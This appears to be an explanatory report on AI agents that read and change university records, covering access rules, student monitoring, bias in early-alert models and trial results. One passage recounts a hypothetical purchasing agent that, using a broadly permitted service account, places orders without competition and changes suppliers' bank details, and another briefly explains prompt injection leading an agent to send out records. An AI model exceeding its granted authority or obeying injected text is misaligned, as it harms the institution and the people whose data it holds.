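# AI agents that act on university data: permissions, audit trails and human oversight

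## What the agents are and what university data they reach

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out steps with software tools. Universities are connecting these agents to their institutional data, the records on students, staff, courses, money and buildings that they use to run themselves. Some agents only answer questions from these records, while others prepare reports, watch for changes or alter the records. A single agent can reach data managed by several offices, so the subject involves privacy law, computer security, statistics and office management.

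### A dean asks for a retention report

Suppose a dean of engineering types a request into the university's reporting site. She wants each department's retention rate, the share of last year's new students who came back this autumn, with a page of explanation.

The site passes her words to a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that produces new text in reply to the text it receives. The model has no direct connection to any database. The surrounding software sends it the request along with a list of tools, each with a name and a description. One tool lists the available tables, another runs a query, and another draws a chart. Sometimes the model produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs. The software then runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model receives, and the model produces its next output. The agent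 consists of the model, the tools and the loop that connects them.

Here the agent's first call is a search for enrolment tables. The student information system is the university's main database of applications, enrolments, grades and student accounts, and staff change it throughout the day. A data warehouse holds copies of records from several systems for analysis and reporting. The warehouse is usually the better place for a retention query, because it keeps data from past terms in a consistent form and a heavy query there does not slow down registration. But many campuses don't have a warehouse. In a survey of 130 campus technology chiefs for the news outlet Inside Higher Ed, 45 percent reported having one (Flaherty and Custer, 2026, *2026 Survey of Campus Chief Technology/Information Officers*).

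An agent also needs definitions for the columns it queries. A student table may have a dozen status codes, and "new student" may or may not include transfers. A semantic layer settles such points in advance through a governed set of definitions, joins and filters between users or agents and the raw tables. The agent can then use "first-year retention" as the university's analysts define it. Without that layer, the agent has to infer the definition from column names, which is one way wrong figures get into reports.

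The agent then writes a query in SQL, the language in which people and programs put questions to most databases. With invented table and column names, it could look like this:

```
SELECT department, COUNT(*) AS entered, SUM(returned) AS came_back
FROM first_year_students
WHERE college = 'Engineering' AND entry_term = 'Fall 2025'
GROUP BY department;
```

The column "returned" holds a 1 for each student who enrolled again in autumn 2026 and a 0 for each who did not, so the query gives two counts per department.

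To run a query for a dean, an agent needs a connection and a login. The connection may use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface through which a service offers selected data and functions to AI agents. A data warehouse could, for example, offer a function that reads data but none that writes it. The login may be the dean's own or a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. With a service account, the database returns whatever data the account's administrators have let it access, unless another control limits the results to what the dean may see.

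The agent receives a small table and calculates the retention rates from it. If the row for civil engineering shows that 102 of 120 students stayed, the department's retention rate is 85 percent. The agent then writes the page and delivers it.

*Agentic AI Ecosystems in Higher Education* (Sudarshan, Sisodia and colleagues, 2026) describes the general form of this loop. A perception module takes in text or data. Short-term memory holds the current task, and long-term memory holds knowledge for later use. A reasoning module picks the next step, an action module carries it out, and a feedback loop checks whether the action worked. In the dean's case, the feedback catches only some errors. If the query names a column that does not exist, the database returns an error message and the agent can try again, but there is no error message if the query runs and counts the wrong students.

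### From chatbot to agentic system

Vendors and universities use the word "agent" loosely. *Agentic AI Development in Higher Education and Implications for Institutional Research* (Zheng and Hoolsema, 2026) offers a usable scale based on how much of the work a person directs. Zheng and Hoolsema, who run planning and analytics at Carnegie Mellon University, adapted the scale from a typology by the Digital Education Council, a membership organisation for universities.

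A chatbot replies to prompts in a conversation. A dean could paste in a table of enrolment counts, ask for a summary and copy the text elsewhere by hand. An AI assistant builds the chat into a work tool and uses what the user has open as context, as when a code editor completes an analyst's half-written line of SQL. It still waits for each prompt. With an agent, the user sets the objective and the software plans and carries out the steps. The University of Missouri System's *AI Agents* explains that people ask a chatbot to write an email, but ask an agent to draft it, send it and monitor for replies.

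Agentic systems are at the far end of the scale. In these systems, an orchestration layer hands each task to one of several specialised agents. One might fetch the retention counts, another write the prose and another send the result to department heads. Zheng and Hoolsema see this mainly as a means of containment, since each agent has its own narrow role and guardrails. Sudarshan and colleagues want several agents because agents that share information across teaching, advising and administration could do things that no single agent can. A university would have to choose how far to separate its agents and how far to let them share information, because any exchange between agents can carry data outside the role meant to contain it. This choice is mostly still ahead, since Zheng and Hoolsema put many of these ideas at an early stage of implementation, and Sudarshan and colleagues describe existing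 set-ups as loosely coupled, with an enrolment chatbot, a scheduling bot and a dashboard running side by side.

The categories on the scale are not sharply divided. Carnegie Mellon has a pilot application in which a dean can ask how many international students the university has had in the last ten years and get a plain-language answer. Zheng and Hoolsema discuss it under "agentic analytics", but a tool that turns one question into one query may choose very few steps for itself. Anyone overseeing such a tool learns less from the label than from how many steps the tool takes between human decisions and whether any of those steps changes a record.

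An embedded agent sits inside software that staff already use, so a registrar finds it on the enrolment screen rather than on a separate site. This makes it convenient but also easy to miss. In *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education*, a January 2026 report from EDUCAUSE, the US association for technology in higher education, one staff member says that AI now sits inside the school's software packages and "the lines are blurred".

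### Which records come within reach

A retention report needs little beyond enrolment records, but other proposed uses need much more data. In the admissions case that Zheng and Hoolsema sketch, an agent extracts data from high-school transcripts, spots missing documents, writes to applicants or school counsellors to request them, and makes an initial assessment before a staff member does the final review. In their student-success case, the agent tracks class attendance, library visits, meal-plan use, assignments and recreation, looks for patterns associated with dropping out, alerts an adviser and books a meeting in the adviser's calendar. They present this as something a university could build in stages over years, and they report no campus that has finished it.

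The agent in the student-success case reads from four or five systems and writes to at least one, the calendar. It also uses records that the university kept for running a dining hall or a library as evidence about a particular student. Each record may not be especially secret on its own, but together they show where a student goes and when.

### How agents arrive on campus

The most visible agents come from the companies that sell universities their record systems. One large vendor, Ellucian, has about 3,000 customers in 50 countries. On 21 April 2026 it launched Ellucian Student, a platform that joins student records to human resources and finance, along with Ellucian Agents, which it describes as automating work across departments in line with each institution's policies (Ellucian, 2026). ListEdTech's *The Future of HigherEd* (2026), an invited outside observer's account of Ellucian's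 annual conference, distinguishes the agents, which carry out workflows, from assistants, which write and summarise, and "capabilities", which supply analysis such as retention insights. For example, a member of staff could ask an agent to resolve a hold that stops a student from registering.

Ellucian's central claim is that its AI is deterministic, meaning that the same situation always leads to the same action. Ellucian's *Deterministic by Design* attributes this to a "Knowledge Graph", a catalogue of 10,000 university processes to which the software matches each request. A fixed workflow can run the same way every time once it has started, but the software must first match a student's loosely worded request to the right workflow, and Ellucian gives no error rate for that step. Sources also differ on the size of the catalogue. The launch statement gives nearly 10,000 workflows, Ellucian's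 *AI That Knows, Not Guesses* gives more than 1,000 processes "encoded into the platform", and ListEdTech's observer reported tens of thousands. Some of the difference may arise because Ellucian has listed more processes than its software can run.

The company's statements about human control are harder to reconcile. In its Knowledge Graph example, a student cannot register because of an unpaid balance and a missing advising clearance. The software sets up an approved payment plan, triggers the advising workflow, clears the hold once the conditions are met and completes the registration, with "no staff coordination required". In *Governance and Control at the Core*, however, Ellucian promises customers that "your people always make the final decisions", and in the example there, a financial aid officer changes an award while the software checks the rules. Both statements can be true if "decision"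 covers the policy that staff wrote beforehand. A university buying the product would want to know, for each workflow, whether staff decide individual cases or only set the policy.

All of this describes what the product should do. The launch statement names no institution that uses the agents and gives no measured results. ListEdTech's observer heard striking efficiency figures at the conference and judged that they would depend on data quality and how each institution sets up the system. Entrinsik, an Ellucian partner, offers somewhat more evidence for a related product, an AI layer it sells on top of its reporting software. It points to live installations and a 96 percent student satisfaction rating for AI in a campus portal. The rating is evidence that students like using the tool, but they would seldom be able to notice a wrong figure.

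Universities also build agents themselves. Carnegie Mellon is piloting a home-grown tool of this kind, and Rowan University has its own system. The University of Kansas' *AI Agents*, June 2026 advice from its AI privacy and risk council, recommends Microsoft's Copilot Studio for agentic work and asks that custom agents for internal use go through IT review before deployment. Some projects fall between buying and building. *Democratizing Data* (Dyer and Morgan, 2026), a conference poster by Southeastern University's technology chief and a vice president of the vendor Jenzabar, presents a tool that turns plain-English questions, including ones about retention, into SQL on the student information system. Dyer and Morgan promise "accurate, permission-based reports" to staff who know no SQL, but their summary includes no test of accuracy.

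A university that builds its agents in-house has the most control over what they can reach, but it must also do the preparatory work that a vendor would otherwise claim to have done. Zheng and Hoolsema want campus leaders to agree on clearly defined metrics before any agent goes live, which in the dean's example means agreeing on who counts as a new student.

Staff bring in the remaining agents themselves, without anyone at the university having to connect them. These are browsers such as Comet, Dia and ChatGPT Atlas, which can navigate sites and fill in forms, and desktop tools such as Claude Code, which can run commands and manage files. If a finance officer signs in to the accounts system and then switches on the browser's agent, the agent can use that system too. When Mid Sweden University banned the three browsers in February 2026, it noted that the browser gains the same access as its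 user. The ban, set out in *Agentic AI browsers ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, and Dia are not permitted* (2026), also covers private devices on the university's network, but not ordinary chat services, where the user chooses what to paste in.

Other universities have set different limits. Kansas tells staff not to let agents control active sessions in clinical, HR, finance or research systems. The University of Vermont's *Agentic AI Guidance*, updated in August 2026, allows approved tools under conditions, and the university has published managed settings for Claude Code. In Flaherty and Custer's survey, 26 percent of technology chiefs agreed that agentic browsers had become a serious privacy or safety issue on their campus. The share was higher at public institutions (33 percent) than at private nonprofit ones (18 percent).

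### How many staff use AI, and how many know the rules

Agents that staff bring to work themselves are the hardest to count, and the best workforce survey measures them only indirectly. EDUCAUSE and three partner associations collected 1,960 responses over two weeks in autumn 2025, nine in ten from people at US institutions. Of the respondents, 94 percent had used AI tools for work in the previous six months, but 54 percent knew of any policy or guideline on doing so. Fifty-six percent had used tools that their institution did not provide.

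Among the people who would normally write the rules, 38 percent of executive leaders and 30 percent of cybersecurity and privacy professionals knew of no policy. EDUCAUSE infers that many institutions have none. That seems the likelier explanation, although managers at a large university can overlook a policy that exists.

The 94 percent figure is probably too high for university staff as a whole. The associations emailed the survey, people chose whether to answer, and a third of respondents work in technology or data. The questionnaire, EDUCAUSE's *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education Survey*, also defines AI tools broadly, counting any software with some AI features, including Canva and Acrobat. It has no question about agents. The closest items are automating repetitive tasks, which 33 percent had done with AI, and managing multi-step processes, which 22 percent had. Someone who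 asked a chatbot for a project plan could reasonably have selected the second.

Flaherty and Custer report that 35 percent of technology chiefs surveyed in March and April 2026 called investment in agentic AI a high or essential priority, compared with 28 percent a year before. Only 6 percent of those invited took part, and the seven-point rise is smaller than the survey's eight-point margin of error, so the trend is uncertain. The question was about spending priorities and doesn't show how many universities now have agents working on their records. In the same survey, 31 percent agreed that their institution has strong data governance for AI.

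## Finding, acting and monitoring

An agent's work on university data comes in three kinds, and the name on the product seldom reveals which of them the agent does.

*Finding* is retrieving information from records or deriving it from them. The dean's agent finds a retention rate even though no table contained it. Finding also includes giving the result to the person who asked for it.

*Acting* means changing a record, sending a message or committing the university to something. An agent that clears a registration hold changes a record, and one that emails a scholarship offer may commit the university to paying. Sending a message counts as acting when it goes to anyone other than the person who made the request, because the recipient may rely on it and the sender may not be able to take it back.

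*Monitoring* is a standing instruction to keep looking and to respond when a condition holds. *Promising Practices for Management* (2024) describes a simple condition used at Curtin University in Australia. The equity team looked for first-year students who had used a course unit's site 15 or fewer times in the first three weeks, then contacted them with advice. The search was finding, the contact was acting, and monitoring adds the standing instruction that links them. Someone chooses the condition in advance, without knowing who will meet it. A dean who asks for a retention rate knows why she wants it, but a monitor set up in August will still be running in November even if nobody remembers why.

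### Agency and autonomy

Two agents that do the same kind of work can differ in how much they may do and how much of it they do alone. Wharton's *Agentic AI Guidelines*, from the business school of the University of Pennsylvania, calls the first agency, meaning the range of actions that people permit and equip a system to take. It calls the second autonomy, meaning how far the system decides and acts without a person stepping in. Neither term implies that the system has a mind. Burley (2025), in *AI Agents in Higher Education*, also describes autonomy in terms of function, as the capacity to operate without moment-to-moment human intervention.

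An agent's agency can be high while its autonomy is low, and vice versa. A financial aid agent would have high agency but low autonomy if it could change awards, holds and student accounts only after an officer confirmed each change. Another agent would have high autonomy but very little agency if it started itself every night, chose its own queries on a single table of room bookings and left a report for one analyst.

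Wharton took its definitions from AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, a framework from Amazon's cloud computing business. AWS explains that an agent can be able to do a lot but have little independence, or the reverse, yet its four "scopes" raise both together. In the lowest scope, the agent only reads, follows a fixed path and waits for a person to start it. In the next, it can make changes once a person approves them. In the third, a person starts the agent and it then acts alone, and in the highest it starts itself. The nightly agent fits none of these because it only reads but runs without a person starting it. A university using the scopes as a checklist would probably put it in the lowest one because it only reads, and would then rely on controls that assume a person started each run.

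The distinction between agency and autonomy matters when choosing a remedy, because removing a permission reduces agency, while adding a person who must decide reduces autonomy. Autonomy is harder to judge from outside. Wharton points out that some systems let the language model decide which actions need a person's consent. An agent in such a system has more autonomy than someone would infer from its approval screen.

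### Cases on the boundary

Suppose an analyst asks a read-only agent about exam arrangements in a large course. The table holds accommodation codes for extra time, a separate room or a note-taker, but no diagnoses. The agent infers from the combination of codes that a named student probably has a particular disability. This is finding, because the agent changed no record and answered only the person who asked. Saving the inference to a student file would be acting. Even without that step, the inferred fact is more sensitive than any single code, and a rule that hides the diagnosis column won't prevent the inference.

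Suppose an agent updates a public enrolment dashboard every Monday, and the university pays each department $6,000 per enrolled student. One week the agent counts 30 withdrawn students as enrolled. Publishing the figure is an act, because it sends a message to everyone who reads the dashboard. If a budget officer reads the number and decides what to pay, the officer commits the money. If the finance system copies the number automatically, the agent's error causes $180,000 in payments, even though the agent has no permissions in that system. What an agent can do therefore depends partly on how other systems use its output. Sudarshan and colleagues want institutional agents to be active participants in a coordinated system rather than "isolated dashboards". Such automatic effects would be routine in a university built that way.

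A draft email that sends itself after 30 minutes is also an act, even though the word "draft" suggests that a person will decide whether to send it. The useful test is what happens when staff do nothing. An ordinary draft stays unsent, but the timed one reaches the student even if the adviser is in a meeting or on leave. The agent therefore has high autonomy, with a chance for someone to object.

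An alert that books a meeting combines monitoring with acting. AWS illustrates its four scopes with a calendar agent, which in the first scope only lists free times and in the fourth notices people agreeing to meet and books the slot unasked. A mistaken booking is a small nuisance among colleagues, but a student who receives an unexpected appointment about "attendance concerns" learns that the university thinks something is wrong, and deleting the entry does not undo that.

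### Whether read-only is safe

Universities often treat read-only access as the safe place to start, with good reason. If an agent's database login cannot write, the agent cannot use it to change a grade, even if it misunderstands a request, plans badly or follows a malicious instruction. A mistake leaves the original records intact, so an analyst can run the query again and correct the answer. Letting the agent run queries without approval is also practical, because a retention report may take a dozen queries, and staff who had to approve each one would soon stop reading them. AWS accordingly lets agents in its second scope query and analyse data on their own, but requires human approval for changes.

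The trouble is that nobody can reliably undo a disclosure either. Wharton warns that agents are probably reaching its systems already, that it has no reliable way to detect them, and that unmanaged tools may be extracting data. A service that stores its conversations also keeps copies of student records after the university has deleted the originals. Wharton's table of what an agent may receive through a Model Context Protocol interface therefore depends on how sensitive the data is and which service receives it:

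- An ordinary commercial account may receive only low-risk data.
- An account under university protection may also receive moderate-risk data.
- Personal data and records covered by FERPA, the US federal law on the privacy of education records, may go only to a protected service that retains nothing. Wharton makes part of this rule depend on whether the university must be able to erase people's data on request.
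- High-risk data may not go to any agent.

Whether the agent can write makes no difference to any of these rules.

"Read-only" also usually describes one connection, while an agent may have several. An agent that can read student records and send email can send out what it reads. It might do so because of prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in a document or page as an instruction. AWS lists prompt injection among the main security challenges even for its lowest, read-only scope. A read-only query can also do harm without an attacker if it returns a wrong figure, such as an incorrect retention rate that leads a dean to close a programme.

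Read-only access therefore protects the records themselves well but does little to protect privacy or ensure accurate answers. It is close to safe when the person asking is already allowed to see the underlying data, the agent has no other way to send it out, and someone can check the answer. A request for a department's retention counts could meet those conditions. A search across accommodation codes would meet them only for the few staff whose job is to handle such records.

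### The student-success agent in parts

Zheng and Hoolsema sketch a student-success agent that would read records from the classroom to the dining hall. Its steps divide into finding, acting and monitoring as follows.

| Step | Kind of work | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Read each student's records from the separate systems | Finding | Read access to all of them |
| Identify patterns that go with dropping out | Finding | Years of past records and outcomes |
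| Watch for a fall in a student's participation | Monitoring | A condition, and someone responsible for it |
| Notify the adviser and recommend a response | Acting | Permission to send messages to staff |
| Book a meeting | Acting | Permission to change the adviser's calendar |
| Tell the student about support services | Acting | Permission to contact students |
| Trigger a second agent's outreach campaign | Acting | Permission to start another agent |

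A university could adopt some of these steps without the others. Analysts could test once, on old records without names, whether meal-plan use predicts dropping out. If it doesn't improve predictions based on attendance, the university has no reason to monitor it. The university could also monitor attendance and leave every message to an adviser.

The monitoring step depends heavily on the chosen condition. A fall in meal-plan use may mean that a student is unwell, or that she has found a job, has moved in with friends or is fasting for Ramadan. The agent can detect only that she is swiping in at the dining hall less often, whereas an adviser could learn the reason in a short conversation.

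The final step needs the most care. Zheng and Hoolsema imagine the second agent promoting university programmes to particular groups of students through several channels. The first agent's output, rather than a person, starts that campaign. An error about one student could lead to a stream of messages, and an error in the pattern could affect a whole group.

### Which students early-alert systems flag and miss

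Universities did the finding and monitoring parts of this work long before language models. Burley cites a 2012 survey in which 93 percent of four-year institutions had an early-alert system, which flags students who seem at risk of failing or leaving. These systems can wrongly flag a student who would have succeeded, or miss one who goes on to fail or leave.

Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024), in *Inside the Black Box*, measured both by racial group. They used a nationally representative survey of Americans who were in tenth grade in 2002, limited to those who later attended a four-year institution. The dataset had 15,244 people. They trained four common types of model on 27 characteristics, such as school grades and family background, to predict who would earn a bachelor's degree. The models were right about 77 percent of the time when tested on people left out of the training data,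 averaged over 30 random splits.

One of the models, a random forest, wrongly predicted failure for 21 percent of Hispanic and 19 percent of Black students who graduated, compared with 12 percent of White and 6 percent of Asian students who did. Among those who did not graduate, it wrongly predicted success for 73 percent of Asian and 65 percent of White students, compared with 33 percent of Black and 28 percent of Hispanic students.

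Which students a biased prediction harms depends on how the university uses it. AERA's *Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased* explains that a biased model could lead a university to refuse admission to Black and Hispanic applicants, or to give such students more support. If the university offers flagged students useful tutoring, the White and Asian students whom the model misses lose out, but if it advises flagged students to choose an easier major, it harms capable Black and Hispanic students. Removing race from the model does little to fix this. Gándara and colleagues describe earlier research in which the racial gaps largely remained whether or not the model used that information.

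Part of the problem is that university records are more informative about some students than others. In *Are algorithms biased in education?*, Bird, Castleman and Song (2025) studied two models for community colleges, one predicting course completion and the other degree completion. They found that administrative data predicted success less well for Black students than for White students, particularly when the students were new. In their 2023 working paper, they showed that the amount of bias also depended on whether "at risk" meant, for example, the bottom tenth of predicted scores or the bottom half, so a seemingly minor administrative choice can affect how fair the system is.

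The most detailed recent figures come from *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), which used 168,550 first-semester records from a public college in Ontario, Canada. The college's alert system ran on a vendor's platform that staff could not inspect, so the researchers built a replica from the same kind of model. The replica used only data the college had at enrolment, and the researchers tested it on 42,138 records that were not used to train it. The table gives the replica's errors after calibration, which adjusts predicted probabilities to bring them closer to actual outcomes.

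| Group | Successful students wrongly flagged | Unsuccessful students missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Under 25 | 6.2% | 43.0% |
| 25 to 35 | 2.1% | 62.1% |
| Over 35 | 3.4% | 66.8% |
| Women | 3.4% | 56.1% |
| Men | 6.9% | 40.6% |
| Domestic students | 7.9% | 43.8% |
| International students | 1.9% | 56.3% |

The model missed at least four in ten unsuccessful students in each of these groups, and two in three of those over 35, so an adviser should not assume that a student who isn't on the list is doing well. Among students whose gender the college recorded as unknown, the model wrongly flagged a third of the successful ones, but that was only about six students, as the test data included just 42 people in this group.

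The exact rates may not apply elsewhere, and McConvey and colleagues could not check their replica against the vendor's system. The college also counts transfer to another institution as failure, so some "unsuccessful" students had only changed institutions.

They then tried six ways of making the results fairer without changing the model, since colleges that buy a system usually can't change its model. One method cut the share of unsuccessful under-25s that the model missed from 43 to 12 percent. But it did so by flagging about half of all students, far more than advisers could meet with, and it wrongly flagged 37 percent of successful under-25s. Another method raised the share of unsuccessful international students that the model missed from 56 to 77 percent. The researchers' version of that method assumed that the smaller group, in this case international students, was the disadvantaged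 one.

Advisers sometimes notice errors that don't show up in averages. EdSurge's *Gates Foundation's College Advising Initiative Had Little Impact on Students* (2019) describes how advisers at Montgomery County Community College disputed flags on students who had high grades and were close to graduating. If an agent had contacted those students directly, the advisers could not have objected first.

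### What happened when universities acted on alerts

Even an accurate alert is useful only if someone responds to it in a way that helps the student. Randomised trials are the best way to test whether a response helps, because they assign students to receive it at random. Several universities have run such trials.

One of the largest trials began in 2016 at 11 US public research universities. The students had low incomes, were the first in their families to attend college, or both. Half received only ordinary advising. The other half were also assigned a dedicated adviser, usually with no more than 150 students, who reviewed their degree plans, received early alerts and contacted them when they seemed to need help. Ten of the universities ran the programme for three years, and Georgia State University ran it for six.

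Ithaka S+R's *MAAPS Advising Experiment*, the independent evaluation, followed 10,037 students for six years. In both groups, 70 percent graduated. The share who had graduated or were still enrolled was 76 percent with the programme and 77 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

The programme raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points at Georgia State, but at the University of California, Riverside, the share of students who had graduated or were still enrolled was five points lower with the programme. Both results warrant some caution. Ithaka S+R counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10 percent of the time. With 11 universities and two outcomes at each, about two such results would appear on average even if the programme did nothing. Georgia State's gain is more believable than most because the university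 ran the programme for twice as long and students there had already shown better grades after four years.

Ithaka S+R blames the overall result on uneven implementation, the short duration at most universities and the pandemic. After three years, University Innovation Alliance's *Proactive Advising* had reported positive results at five campuses. It noted that the three with statistically significant results had followed the programme most closely. By the sixth year, only Georgia State had a significant gain in graduation.

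It is hard to say how much of that gain came from the alerts. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, examined the records of 5,269 meetings between Georgia State's advisers and students in the programme. For each type of help the advisers gave, they tested whether it was linked to students' later results in a way that data available to an algorithm could not explain. Such a link would suggest that the advisers knew something that was not in the data. Five types of help, which made up about two-thirds of all the help given, showed this link. The advisers' notes mention money troubles, career goals and personal circumstances.

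Schechtman and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot prove the advisers' judgement caused the better results, and they did not have the risk scores from the time. Still, the test suggests that the conversation contributed a good deal. That conversation still happens if an agent books the meeting, but not if the agent sends a message instead.

Smaller studies had similar results. *Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education* (2022) found that an early warning system at a large Dutch university accurately predicted which first-year students were at risk, but giving counsellors that information neither reduced dropout nor improved grades. *The Impact of Proactive Student-Success Coaching Using Predictive Analytics* (Hall, 2017) found no significant overall benefit from coaching triggered by such alerts at community colleges.

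The Centre for Transforming Access and Student Outcomes in Higher Education (TASO) commissioned trials of cheaper responses at two British universities, Nottingham Trent and Sheffield Hallam. TASO's *Using learning analytics to prompt student support interventions* reports that adding a support call to an email alert made no measurable difference to at-risk students' engagement. Both groups received an alert, so the trials tested only the effect of the extra call.

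Three more trials appear in TASO's *Improving student wellbeing using analytics* (2026). They tested messages that pointed students with low engagement towards wellbeing support.

- The University of East Anglia enrolled 3,631 students and emailed those who had attended less than 60 percent of their classes by week five. Half of them received a 100-word email in place of the usual 700-word one. More of them clicked to confirm that they had read it (28 percent against 8 percent), but their attendance was no better.
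- Northumbria University enrolled 13,122 students. It used a wellbeing survey in one group and a predicted risk of leaving in another to decide who should receive an email about a specific kind of support. The other students in those two groups received a generic email, and a third group received none. Neither method led more students to seek support.
- The University of Staffordshire enrolled 2,277 first-year students and sent an app notification when attendance over two weeks fell below 60 percent. Compared with students who got no notification, there was no significant change in attendance or in use of the online learning site.

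Northumbria's data also suggest that a university using low engagement to find unhappy students would have found mostly other students. Across the trial, the wellbeing survey or the engagement-based prediction flagged 3,093 students as at risk, but both flagged only 261 of them (8 percent). Given how many students each method flagged, about 200 would have been on both lists even if wellbeing and predicted risk were unrelated.

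None of these trials tested an agent built on a language model. An agent could write more personal messages and send them sooner, which might help. But the Dutch counsellors already had accurate predictions, and improving them would not have given the counsellors a more effective way to respond.

A university that wants to test its own agent also has to plan how to collect and keep the data. *Academically at risk BCom students Post trial review* (Ho, 2026) lists unusable data among the problems with a failed 2024 trial of support for second- and third-year commerce students. TASO warns that analytics systems can overwrite past data. Evaluators therefore need to save what the monitor showed on the day it raised each alert.

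### Early help and constant watching

Monitoring is meant to reach students who do not ask for help. One East Anglia student told TASO's evaluators that after missing two weeks of classes, "you start to feel like you can't attend anymore". The university's email went out in week seven. Another student supported "forcing a meeting" because many students who need help will not seek it. An agent that checks every day could alert an adviser in week two, when catching up is still fairly easy.

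Monitoring what students do may also be fairer than making predictions from their personal characteristics. In *The effectiveness of learning analytics for identifying at-risk students in higher education*, Foster and Siddle found that the odds of an alert at Nottingham Trent were 43 percent higher for students from disadvantaged backgrounds, although the system did not use their background to target them. Foster and Siddle see this as support reaching the people who need it. That is right if the support works, but otherwise these students just get more warnings.

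The main objection is that monitoring affects every student, including the majority who never need help. The proposed student-success agent would read records of meals and exercise, parts of life in which students don't expect the university to assess them. Students who know this may swipe in at dinner just to look well, or stop using their gym cards. McConvey and colleagues describe how a student who is managing well may take a flag as a judgement that she does not belong. At Staffordshire, where the monitor used only attendance, a staff member recalled one student's anger at being watched, though most of the others were receptive.

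Defenders can reply that universities already hold these records and the problems are familiar. Burley argues that existing ethical frameworks are well equipped to deal with privacy and surveillance in systems that work in the background. But the dining hall recorded the meal to charge for it, and whether the university may lawfully use the record for another purpose is a separate question. An agent could also read every student's meal records each day. No adviser has time to do that, and this lack of time has protected students' privacy without anyone planning it.

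Another response is to ask students for consent. Northumbria did, and 54 percent of its 24,575 enrolled students agreed. Not all of the other 46 percent objected, since the sign-up process was complicated. But a university that asks could lose coverage of a similar share of its students, possibly including some who most need help.

A university could also ask students how they are. Northumbria ran its wellbeing survey at enrolment, before there was any attendance to monitor, and students knew what they were disclosing. TASO suggests that universities test this approach and direct students to support immediately. In the trial, however, the emails that followed the survey worked no better than the others, perhaps because they arrived four to 12 weeks later.

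Wonkhe's *Nudge emails don't work but humans do* contrasts the failed messages with two small schemes led by people, one offering gym and art sessions and the other one-to-one coaching. The title slightly overstates the case, since dedicated advisers made no overall difference across the 11 American universities. But the only large gain in any of these trials came at a university that kept up dedicated advising for six years.

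On this evidence, a university has good reason to monitor a few academic signs, such as missed classes and assignments, if advisers have time to follow up. The British trials did not use meal or recreation records, so there is little reason yet to add them. A university that wants to use them should first show that they identify students whom attendance records miss, and that those students benefit from the help they then receive.

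## Whose authority an agent uses

An adviser can open a student's record because her job requires it and the university has given her an account that allows it. An agent that opens the same record for her has no job at the university, so its access has to come from someone who does. How it gets that access determines how much data it can reach, whose name goes into the log and how the university can stop it.

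### Capability, permission and authority

*Capability* is what software can do with the tools it has. An agent with a database tool can write a query that changes grades. *Permission* is what a system's settings let an account do. If the agent's login can only read, the database rejects that query. *Authority* is what the university has entitled a person or program to do, and for what purpose. A registrar has authority to correct a grade after an appeal but not as a favour to a friend, although the database would accept both changes.

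An account's permissions are often wider than its user's authority. If a student records system can't limit advisers to their own students, each adviser's account can open every record, and only training and the risk of discovery keep advisers from doing so. An agent using an adviser's account can also open every record, and it may not apply a limit that exists only in a staff handbook.

Systems enforce permissions in two steps. Authentication establishes who is making a request, for example with a password and a code sent to a phone. Authorisation determines what that person or program may do. Agents complicate authentication because a correct password at 9 a.m. shows that an adviser logged in, but not that she, rather than her agent, made a request at 3 p.m. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises organisations on digital identity. Its *Back to the Future* warns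 that people now commonly share their own credentials with agents, which leaves gaps in accountability.

### Borrowed sessions, delegated access and agent accounts

When a user logs in to a website, the site gives her browser a piece of data called a session cookie. The browser sends the cookie back with every later request, so she does not have to log in again. An agent that controls the browser uses the same session, so the site receives the agent's requests from her account and network address and logs them as hers. A firewall can block some known agents, but Wharton acknowledges that this can fail when an agent works through the user's own browser.

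The university can end a borrowed session or disable the account, but either step also locks out the adviser. It cannot remove the agent's access to grades while keeping its access to the timetable. If the adviser also gave the agent her password, the agent may be able to log in again until she changes it.

An agent has delegated access when a particular person grants it part of their own access. An adviser, for example, signs in and approves a list of what the agent may do, and the service issues the agent a separate credential. If that credential includes both the adviser's and the agent's names, the destination system can log that the agent made the request on the adviser's behalf. She or an administrator can cancel the grant without interrupting her work. Wharton also wants the agent's access to end when the adviser loses hers, such as when she moves to another office.

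An agent can also have its own account, often a service account. The destination system then receives the account's name but may receive nothing that identifies the requester, so a report for the provost and one for a student worker can look the same in its log. An administrator cannot use the account to cut off a single user, because disabling it cuts off everyone who uses the agent and stops any other programs that share the account.

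*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical team that, facing a tight deadline, gives a purchasing agent an existing service account with broad permissions. Within two weeks the agent has placed orders without competition and changed suppliers' bank details. The account's permissions let it do these things, although no one had given it the authority. Bradshaw blames, among other things, long-lived credentials and the lack of a named sponsor.

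These arrangements can be combined. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it. An adviser's agent would then have its own identity but use access that the adviser delegated. No user requests a nightly check of enrolment totals, so there is nobody to delegate access to the agent that runs it. An account used only by that agent, with narrow permissions and a named owner, suits the job better.

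### The intersection rule

The limits on an agent fit into one rule:

**effective access = the user's rights ∩ the agent's grant ∩ the task's scope ∩ what the destination system permits**

Each of the four terms is a set of allowed operations, such as "read this student's grades". The symbol ∩ means intersection, so the agent may perform only the operations that are in all four sets.

Suppose an adviser is responsible for 300 of a university's 20,000 students. The system offers six operations for each student. Five read data (courses, grades, holds, advising notes and accommodation codes), and the sixth books an appointment. The adviser asks an agent to check whether one of her students can graduate in May, and to book an appointment if not.

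| Term | What it allows | Operations |
|---|---|---:|
| User's rights | All six operations for her 300 students | 1,800 |
| Agent's grant | All five kinds of reading, with no limit on which students | 100,000 |
| Task's scope | Reading courses, grades and notes, and booking, for one student | 4 |
| What the destination permits | Reading courses, grades and holds, and booking, for any student | 80,000 |
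| Effective access | Reading courses and grades for one student | 2 |

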